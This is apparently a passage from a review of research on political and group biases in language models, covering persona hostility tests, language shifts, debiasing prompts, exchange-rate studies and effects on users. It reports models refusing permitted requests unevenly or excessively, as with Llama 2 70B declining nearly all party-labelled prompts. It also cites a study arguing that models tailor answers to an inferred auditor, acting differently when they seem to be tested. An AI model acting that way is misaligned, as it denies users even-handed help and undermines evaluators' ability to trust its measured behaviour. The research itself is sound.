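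A more direct test of hostility is to have a model finish sentences that begin "We are" or "They are". Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested 77 models this way and found humanlike patterns of favouring one's own group and disparaging others. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, had five models write 2,000 sentences without a persona, then more after being given a political one with an instruction such as "Consider yourself a Conservative". GPT-4.1 then rated each sentence from 0 to 100 for favouritism or hostility. The table shows the average hostility of the "They are" sentences for four of the models.

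| Model | Default | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45 | 69 | 87 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 61 | 70 | 77 |
| Grok 3 | 60 | 73 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 | 64 | 91 | 95 |

Both personas raised hostility in every model shown, and the conservative one raised it more. The fifth model, Gemma 2, also wrote more hostile sentences as a conservative than as a liberal. Liberal personas generally showed at least as much solidarity with their own side as conservative personas did, and the gap was widest in Llama 3.1 (92 against 76). When the researchers had each persona write specifically about the opposing party, hostility rose by a further 9% for liberals and 8% for conservatives.

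This looks like an association between conservatism and unkind conduct, which the moral foundations questionnaires mostly did not show. The conservative personas in the Smith-Vaniz study exaggerated concern for authority and purity but scored only slightly lower than the liberal ones on care. A model may describe conservatives as caring when it fills in a questionnaire and still write angry sentences in their voice.

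GPT-4.1 was both a subject and the judge, though, and if it rates conservative language as more hostile than people do, every model's conservative persona will get a higher score. Its ratings differed from human ones by 12.6 points on average, more than the gap between the two personas in three of the four models above. Averaging over many sentences removes random errors but not a consistent bias. A separate analysis with a fixed list of happy and sad words also found the conservative text more negative, by 0.25 on a nine-point scale, but some of the words responsible, such as "poverty" and "violence", describe topics rather than attitudes to other people.

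The default scores are even harder to interpret. Without a persona, the words the models used most similarly to "they" included "lovely", "dancing" and "multicolored", so many of these sentences probably weren't about a rival group at all. Part of the increase under a persona may just reflect a change of subject to politics. The comparison between the two personas is more useful because it avoids this problem.

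Prama and colleagues also tested OLMoE, an open model. It scored 13 for hostility by default, 20 when playing a liberal and 22 when playing a conservative. They attribute these low scores to the lack of social media in its training data. But OLMoE is also much smaller than the leading commercial models, and may be worse at playing a partisan.

### Another language

*The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2026), first released as a preprint in October 2025, compares the effects of personas with those of a change of language. It covers eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. It measures the politics that models attribute to social groups, such as French speakers, rather than the morals they attribute to political groups, but it does show whether a model's answers stay the same when only the language changes.

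The researchers gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire with an economic and a social scale. They scored each scale from −1 (fully left-wing or libertarian) to +1 (fully right-wing or authoritarian). All eight models started out left-wing and libertarian in English. The researchers then, for example, told each model in English that it was a "French speaking person", and separately gave it the questionnaire in French without a persona. The table shows some of the larger effects on the economic scale, where a positive shift is a move to the right.

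| Model and language | Default score in English | Shift with a persona | Shift in the language itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, French | −0.81 | −0.01 | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Czech | −0.70 | +0.15 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Czech | −0.83 | +0.26 | +0.49 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Italian | −0.57 | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Italian | −0.92 | +0.38 | +0.27 |

Changing the language often affected the answers more than describing its speakers did, although the opposite was true for Llama 4 Scout in Italian. In all five cases, the answers stayed on the economic left. On the social scale, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite crossed the midpoint in Czech, moving from −0.25 to about +0.11. Overall, the lean mostly kept its direction but became much smaller.

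Löhr and colleagues interpret the language shifts as implicit stereotypes. A simpler explanation is that the models answered less consistently outside English. A model that starts near −1 can hardly move further left, so a few random answers will push its score to the right, whatever it associates with Czech speakers. This would also explain why some models moved in the same direction in every language tested.

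The shifts may come from only a few changed answers. Many of the published economic scores differ in steps of about 0.08 or 0.10, which is probably the effect of changing one answer. Gemini's shift in French would then come from two or three changed answers. The researchers also put all the statements into a single request, so one answer could influence the next. They acknowledge earlier criticism that results from this questionnaire are unstable when the prompt changes.

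Translation can also change what a test measures. In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*, Liu, Feng and colleagues adapted the "we" and "they" test to Mandarin for ten models and 240 social groups. Written Mandarin has both a default word for "they" and an explicitly feminine one, so researchers must choose between them.

The best multilingual evidence on associations with groups is still the story study by Le Jeune and colleagues, which found some links in all ten languages, while others varied by language. Nobody seems to have run Bali and colleagues' scenarios in a second language. Doing so would show whether the link with capitalists depends on how people use the word "capitalist" in English.

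### Instructions to avoid stereotypes

People sometimes correct a stereotyped judgement once they notice it. Jeoung and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in models with three additions to the prompt:

- The warning explained that people tend to overestimate how common a group's distinctive traits are, and told the model to answer in light of this.
- The request for reasons added "Please give reasons for your answer".
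- The feedback prompt showed the model its first answer along with the warning, and asked for a revised answer.

They measured the results with a score called kappa:

κ = R / p

Kappa is based on the answer that most distinguishes Republicans from Democrats in the model's output. R is how many times more often the model gives that answer for Republicans than for Democrats, and p is the share of real Republicans who choose it. A high kappa means the model relies heavily on an answer that sets Republicans apart but that few of them actually give.

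R would be infinite if the model never gave the answer for Democrats, so the researchers add one to the count for every option. For example, on the scale from liberal to conservative, GPT-4 placed Republicans at 6 in all 20 runs and never placed Democrats there. With the added counts, R is 21/1, or 21. About 37% of real Republicans chose 6, so kappa is 21/0.37, or about 57.

These are the average kappas for the moral foundations questionnaire. The corresponding figure for real people's answers is 23.

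| Model | No instruction | Warning | Reasons | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 192 | 57 | 67 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | 157 | 48 | 49 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72 | 29 | 37 | 53 |
| Gemini Pro | 59 | 43 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20 | 21 | 21 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19 | 14 | 21 | 21 |

GPT-4 appears to improve greatly under every instruction, while Qwen2.5 72B changes only under feedback. But some of the improvement may come from how kappa is calculated. A model that always gives the same answer gets a higher kappa the more often the researchers ask, because of the extra counts. R can reach 21 with 20 identical answers but only 6 with five, a factor of 3.5 lower.

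On four of the ten election questions, GPT-4's kappa fell by a factor of exactly 3.5 under both the warning and the request for reasons. On the liberal to conservative scale, for instance, it fell from 56.65 to 16.18. The same drop would occur if GPT-4 had given the same answers as before but the researchers had asked only five times. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, and the paper itself describes 20 runs. If it is right, the warning and the request for reasons did not change GPT-4's answers to those four questions.

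The same problem could explain GPT-4's drop from 157 to 48 and 49 on the moral questions, a factor of just over three. Its drop to 18 under feedback, a factor of more than eight, seems too large for the problem alone to explain, so feedback probably did change some of GPT-4's answers.

Kappa and the exaggeration factor (gamma) give almost opposite results for these models, so a kappa below the human figure is not reliable evidence that a model has overcorrected by making the two parties look more alike than they are. Qwen2.5 72B exaggerated Republicans' moral priorities the most (gamma 0.90), yet its kappa was below the human figure even before any instruction. Llama 2 70B had the highest kappa but showed almost no exaggeration on average (gamma 0.02). GPT-4's score of 18 is therefore not enough to tell whether feedback corrected or overcorrected its picture of Republicans. To find out, researchers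 would need to compare its average placements before and after the instruction with those of real voters.

Dong and colleagues tested shorter instructions on GPT-4o's own political lean. "Be mindful of not being biased" reduced the gap between Democratic and Republican statements only from 3.96 to 3.78. Telling the model not to discriminate based on political stances reduced it to 3.00, a drop of about a quarter. They call these effects negligible, which slightly understates the second. The equivalent instruction about gender reduced a gap between hostile statements about men and women by 72%. Post-training may have prepared the model better for requests about gender than for those about politics.

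Cao and colleagues report that their audit of invented characters stays stable when they add role-play or debiasing instructions to the prompt. They consider this a strength, because a measure that changed with every instruction would be useless for comparing models. But if the scores barely moved, asking for less biased characters did little to remove the associations. The associations could still have weakened in every model if only the ranking of the models stayed the same. The audit's standard prompt already asks for "diverse" profiles, so a further instruction may have less effect.

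Training can have a larger effect than prompting. When Prama and colleagues put three examples in the prompt, the hostility score of a small Llama 2 model fell from 75 to 60. After they trained it on balanced judgements, the score fell to 18. But the training data and the test came from the same project, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of bias.

### When a model declines to answer

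A model that won't rate a group may have no association with it, or may have one that it doesn't state. Gemini Pro is an example of the second case. When Jeoung and colleagues asked the plain question, it refused to say where the parties stood on government aid to Black Americans, but it answered when the prompt included either the warning about stereotypes or the request for reasons. The refusal evidently depended on the wording, and the model associated the parties with positions on aid even when it didn't state them.

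Refusals can also distort results based on the remaining answers. In another of the group's experiments, models judged whether politicians' statements were true. Llama 2 70B answered 73% of the time when it saw only the statement, but 4% of the time when the prompt also named the speaker's party. Its accuracy on Democrats' statements appeared to rise from 48% to 74% when the party was named, but the second figure comes from only about 23 of the 1,440 Democratic statements, so it is weak evidence of how the model treats Democrats. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro answered at least 94% of the time with the party named, so the problem was limited to Llama 2 70B, which was unusually cautious.

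Researchers handle refusals in different ways. Dong and colleagues ran extra prompts to replace the 1–2% of answers that were missing, and noted that refusals might themselves reflect values. Replacing so few answers does little harm. But in Bali and colleagues' study, how researchers treat GPT-4's "unknown" answers on political ideology could determine the result.

If a prompt says only that a person lies, "unknown" is the right answer to a question about the person's politics, so a neutral answer isn't necessarily evasive. The pattern across questions reveals more than any single answer. A model is consistent if it declines for every group, and for good and bad acts alike, but it is still distinguishing between groups if it declines to call conservatives dishonest and readily calls liberals honest.

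### Do changeable answers reveal a belief?

Some researchers argue that a model whose answers change with the prompt has no stable belief to measure. The results above give this argument some support. GPT-4o's political lean reversed when a prompt called it a Republican, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite crossed the midpoint of the social scale in Czech, and flipping a rating scale can turn a small gap into a large one. On this view, a bias score describes a model and a prompt together rather than the model alone.

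The models also do not seem to store a single, fixed association. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) traces the "us versus them" pattern through the internal connections of two GPT-2 models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The connections involved in describing "us" only partly overlap with those involved in describing "them", and they reorganise when the model is trained further. Interfering with them reduces the bias but also makes the model worse at language in general.

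A model can have a real tendency even if its scores vary with the wording of the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers ask about capitalists in 20 different ways. If the scores average −0.30 and nearly all of them are negative, the direction of the association is stable even though its size varies. If they average −0.05 and half are positive, the direction depends on the wording. Researchers need more than one prompt to distinguish these two cases.

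If a model answers differently when given a persona, that is weak evidence that its default is unstable, because it was told to answer differently. A model that can write as a Republican on request still has a default without that request. Prompt changes that don't assign a side are a fairer test, and GPT-4o's lean persisted under those that Dong and colleagues tried.

Agreement between prompts is convincing only if the prompts differ in ways that could change the result. Twenty rewordings that all force a choice between socialist, capitalist and communist could all share the same flaw. So far, the evidence for the link between capitalists and unethical acts is that twelve models agree on essentially one task, plus a check with three templates. The direction of the link is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the link would remain if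 the models could answer "unknown", or if the prompt used a phrase such as "supporter of free markets".

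## Do the associations affect how models treat people and what people believe?

A default association can do harm by leading a model to decide differently about members of a group or to pass the association on to readers. In experiments with invented cases, models have made decisions biased by race and gender. Experiments have also shown that a chatbot can change what people believe about their political opponents, though in the most detailed tests the change was for the better. For political groups, most of the evidence on decisions comes from forced choices between imaginary people. It is still only an inference that a model which links capitalists with lying would treat an actual capitalist worse.

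### From forced choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred models' preferences by making them choose between two outcomes. The prompt describes both outcomes, asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders. Most of them were at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

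They then looked for a scale that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how much the model seems to want it, which varies a little from one choice to the next. The chance of choosing outcome x over outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns the result into a probability. To compare lives, the researchers gave the models outcomes that involved different numbers of people from different groups, and fitted a curve for each group:

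U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of people, and a and b are constants for the group. The exchange rate is the number of people from one group whose utility equals that of one person from another. For GPT-4o, the rate was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the United States.

Such ratios can be large even when the model's preference is mild. Suppose, with invented numbers, that σ is 1 for every outcome, a is 0.2 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 0.5 higher for Japan. Offered equal numbers of people, the model would mildly prefer the Japanese group, picking it about 64% of the time. But the exchange rate would be e^(0.5/0.2), or about 12 American lives for one Japanese life. A model whose choices depend little on the number of people has a low a, which makes every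 ratio more extreme.

### Socialists, capitalists and communists again

In November 2025, the pseudonymous writer Arctotherium (2025) applied the method to newer models and to political affiliation. According to a summary by the news site Pirate Wires, most of the models valued environmentalists and socialists above capitalists, and Claude strongly preferred communists. In Arctotherium's earlier test of race and sex, only one model, a version of Grok, was roughly egalitarian.

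This result is informal and best treated as a lead, but it puts socialists and capitalists in the same order as Bali and colleagues' study, which used a different task. The two tasks don't measure the same thing, since a model could expect capitalists to lie more and still value their lives equally. Both results could also reflect the tone of the word "capitalist". A label's tone matters, because exchange rates for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" differ widely even though both labels describe the same people.

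More recent forced-choice data exist, but not for political groups. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, which went online in 2026, covers models including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ranks prominent people, companies and countries using each model's answers to questions such as which of two people it trusts more to do the right thing. A ranking of individual politicians may reflect what each person did, which is also a weakness of Kumar and colleagues' results for Nixon and Kennedy.

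### Would a model act on these preferences?

The prompt in *Utility Engineering* doesn't specify that choosing one group means letting the other die. A model may therefore treat the options as two pieces of news and choose the better one. When a critic reran the experiment with the original wording, GPT-4o's answers implied an exchange rate of 6.2 American lives per Japanese life. The rate fell to 1.7 with prompts that spelled out who would die under each option. For religion, it fell from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. Most of the gap disappeared in both cases, though the groups stayed in the same order.

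The "A" or "B" format is another problem, because GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally when researchers gave it a neutral option. It also showed little explicit bias when Li and colleagues let it answer "unknown". According to *Utility Engineering*'s lead author, the rates also move much closer to equality when models reason before they choose. The dashboard switches reasoning off, so its rankings may be a poor guide to models that people normally use with reasoning on.

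Models may also adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that this happens with the fixed questionnaires that place most leading models on the left. When the questions seem to come from a researcher, a model may give answers that researchers would be likely to favor. Their argument concerns a model's own political lean, but it could also apply to a bare question about whose life is worth more, which looks at least as much like a test as those questionnaires do.

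Mazeika and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that the preferences are coherent. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, so the answers are unlikely to be random. But the rerun with the clearer prompt suggests that a model can be consistent within one format and still give different answers in another.

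The researchers also checked whether models follow these preferences when writing freely. One question was which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire if it could save only one. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time, well above what guessing among many paintings would give, so the utilities predict some choices outside the original format. But the models were still only stating a choice, and the prediction was wrong nearly 40% of the time. A decision about an actual person would come with context, such as a medical file or job application, that could matter more than a weak preference between groups.

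### Unequal help with opposing topics

Writing tasks are closer to everyday use. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matched requests to argue for and against subjects on opposite sides of politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, and offered criticism of particular laws and movements instead.

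GPT-5.5 was also the judge. It compared the two answers in each pair for one-sided framing, which gives the sentiment score, and separately rated how helpful each answer was.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21% | 52% |
| Qwen3-14B after extra training | 62% | 95% |

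These scores are much lower than those in Anthropic's test of even-handedness, where most models passed on about 90% of pairs or more. The two tests used different models and different rules, and a judge with a list of 38 manipulation techniques will flag more problems. The ranking of the models stayed the same under other judges, which makes it more reliable than the percentages. "Helpfulness consistency" is a misleading name, because it averages the ratings of single answers. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped both.

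None of this shows that the models treat people differently, since the requests concern topics and public figures. The extra training produced a more interesting result for group associations. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 500 prompts for balance and another 500 for helpfulness. For the balance prompts, a second model compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. Unhelpful answers received no reward, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing.

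The researchers then measured the model's exchange rates between lives, which the training had not targeted. The rates had moved closer to equality for race, religion, political orientation and public figures. So a model's even-handedness in writing seems to be connected to how it values groups. Both may come from the same underlying associations, or the training may have taught the model a general rule to treat paired subjects alike, which it then applied to pairs of lives. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it tested only one, fairly small model.

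### Judging whether a politician is telling the truth

Jeoung and colleagues tested a decision that does involve honesty by asking models to judge whether politicians' statements were true, with and without the speaker's party in the prompt. Of the 3,547 statements, 2,107 came from Republicans. The table shows the accuracy of the three models that answered nearly every time.

| Model | Republican statements, party hidden | Republican statements, party named | Democratic statements, party hidden | Democratic statements, party named |
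|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.8% | 58.9% | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4 | 70.7% | 71.9% | 63.2% | 66.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 63.6% | 62.7% | 60.3% | 61.5% |

Comparing accuracy between the parties directly would be misleading, because about 62% of the Republican statements in this collection were false, against 44% of the Democratic ones. A model that called everything false would score much higher on the Republican statements. GPT-4 was more accurate on Republican statements even without the party named, and naming the party narrowed the gap.

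The better comparison is between the prompts with and without the party named. Only GPT-3.5's accuracy changed much, falling 6.9 points on Republican statements and 1.6 on Democratic ones when the party was named. Its false positive rate rose from 16% to 26% for Republicans and from 13% to 19% for Democrats. If a false positive is a false statement labelled true, which fits the prompt's use of 1 for "true", then naming the party made GPT-3.5 more likely to label false statements true, especially those from Republicans. This suggests that the larger drop in accuracy for Republicans was not due to prejudice against them. By the same definition, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro also labelled more false statements from both parties as true.

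A model with a strong link between Republicans and dishonesty should have moved the other way. But the test is too rough to rule out such a link, because a statement about taxes or abortion often reveals the speaker's party before the prompt names it. Attaching each party's label to the same statement would have been a cleaner design.

### Can a caricature make people more accurate?

The Republican bot in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* exaggerated Republicans' views, but less than Democrats did, so talking to it could still make Democrats' beliefs about Republicans more accurate. The researchers tested this and related effects in five experiments on 3,960 American partisans.

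In one of them, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered six questions about buying environmentally friendly products, on a scale from 1 to 5, and estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer. They then spent ten minutes asking GPT-4o about environmental policy. The model was instructed to reply as a typical member of the other party. Afterward, they repeated their estimates. The errors and the improvement in the table are in standard deviations.

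| | Views of Republicans | Views of Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Party members' real average | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| The bot's average | 3.08 | 4.58 |
| The bot's error | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| The other party's error before the chat | 1.49 | 0.24 |
| The other party's improvement after it | 0.71 | 0.22 |

Democrats initially thought the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican actually mildly supported them. The bot also understated that support, but by much less, so listening to it made Democrats' beliefs more accurate.

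The Republican participants also became slightly more accurate, which is harder to explain because their views of Democrats were already more accurate than the bot's. Perhaps they had erred in the opposite direction from the bot, so a small move towards it brought them closer to the real average. Or the bot's questionnaire answers, which the researchers used to calculate its error, may have differed from its replies in conversation.

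This experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement in accuracy may come from answering the same questions twice. There is stronger evidence that the chats made people feel warmer towards the other side. In a separate experiment, 679 Democrats talked to a Republican bot, debated cats and dogs with a bot, or played Space Invaders. Afterwards, those who had talked to the Republican bot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 on average, compared with 17 in each of the other two groups.

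People were also more willing to talk to a bot than to a person from the other party. In one experiment, participants chose between a three-minute conversation about immigration and reflecting on their own death. They would accept about 9.7 minutes of reflection to avoid a person from the other party, but only 5.1 minutes to avoid a bot. In another experiment, 67% of those who had talked to a bot from the other party then chose a real conversation with an opponent, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

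In an experiment with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute chat raised ratings of Republicans by almost ten points at first. A week later, the increase was only about one point, which could easily be due to chance. When the researchers combined this group with people from the earlier warmth experiment, a small effect remained after a week, mostly among strong partisans.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 mini rate all 4,012 conversations. The political bots differed from the control bots mainly in how often they contradicted stereotypes, and less in how friendly they sounded. A model can evidently exaggerate a group's average position and still correct some of what people believe about that group.

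Environmental shopping isn't a moral trait, however, so the result may not apply to moral traits. A bot like the models in Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' study would leave a typical person's error about respect for authority unchanged if it were given only an ideology, and could increase that error if it were given a detailed biography. This is a projection from two separate studies, and no experiment described here has tested it.

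### Other ways to pass on a picture

A model's political lean can also influence users. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) had people complete political tasks with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. People moved towards the views of a liberal or conservative chatbot even when it opposed their own party. In another randomised experiment, voters who discussed political issues with a chatbot became up to five percentage points more likely to express the same preferences as the chatbot. These effects concern opinions on issues, and a chatbot could change someone's view on taxes without changing how honest they think conservatives are.

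Research itself is a less obvious channel, because some researchers use models in place of survey respondents. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested whether simulated Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other as real ones do. They repeated three surveys:

- In a Pew survey, people rated each party's members on traits such as morality and intelligence.
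- A study of democratic norms asked whether each party's members would undermine democracy to help their own side.
- A study of prejudice asked people how they thought the other party saw them.

The Pew survey is unusually relevant because it covers moral conduct. In both parties, real partisans rated their own side much more favourably than their opponents did, by about 1.6 points. A good simulation has to reproduce this disagreement, including people's mistaken views.

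Kang and colleagues found that existing ways of creating personas were too "shallow" for this. The model tended to answer as an outsider would imagine a member of the group answering. They got closer to the human results by having base models invent life stories in the form of interviews, averaging about 2,500 tokens. A second model removed replies that contradicted earlier ones. At best, the stories brought the distribution of answers 87% closer to the human one.

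When a model simulates voters from a simple instruction such as "You are a Republican", its answers may partly reflect the stereotype of a Republican. A study of political hostility that uses these answers could then present the stereotype as a finding about voters. This harm is plausible but inferred, because Kang and colleagues compared simulated answers with human ones and did not study how readers interpreted them.

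### Does a stronger association mean worse treatment?

Bai and colleagues found a correlation between GPT-4's word pairings and its decisions. This comes closest to an answer, but both tasks were in the same prompt and neither concerned politics. Deas and McKeown found a link between a model's internal impressions and the quality of its replies, but it concerns individual users rather than groups.

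The table gives a crude comparison of results for political groups from the two halves of the study by Jeoung and colleagues. It lists each model's exaggeration factor for Republicans beside the change in its accuracy on Republican statements when the prompt named the party.

| Model | Gamma, moral foundations | Gamma, election questions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | 1.66 | −6.9 points |
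| Gemini Pro | 0.45 | 1.66 | −0.9 points |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.89 | +1.2 points |

On moral foundations, the model that exaggerated least lost the most accuracy. On the election questions, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro exaggerated equally, but only GPT-3.5 lost much accuracy. Three models are far too few to show that no link exists, and Jeoung and colleagues say their experiment can't establish a causal effect. Gamma may also be the wrong predictor, because it measures beliefs about priorities and policy, while the task is about who tells the truth. Bali and colleagues' tendency score is closer to measuring that, but their models only guessed which group a person belonged to and made no other decisions about them.
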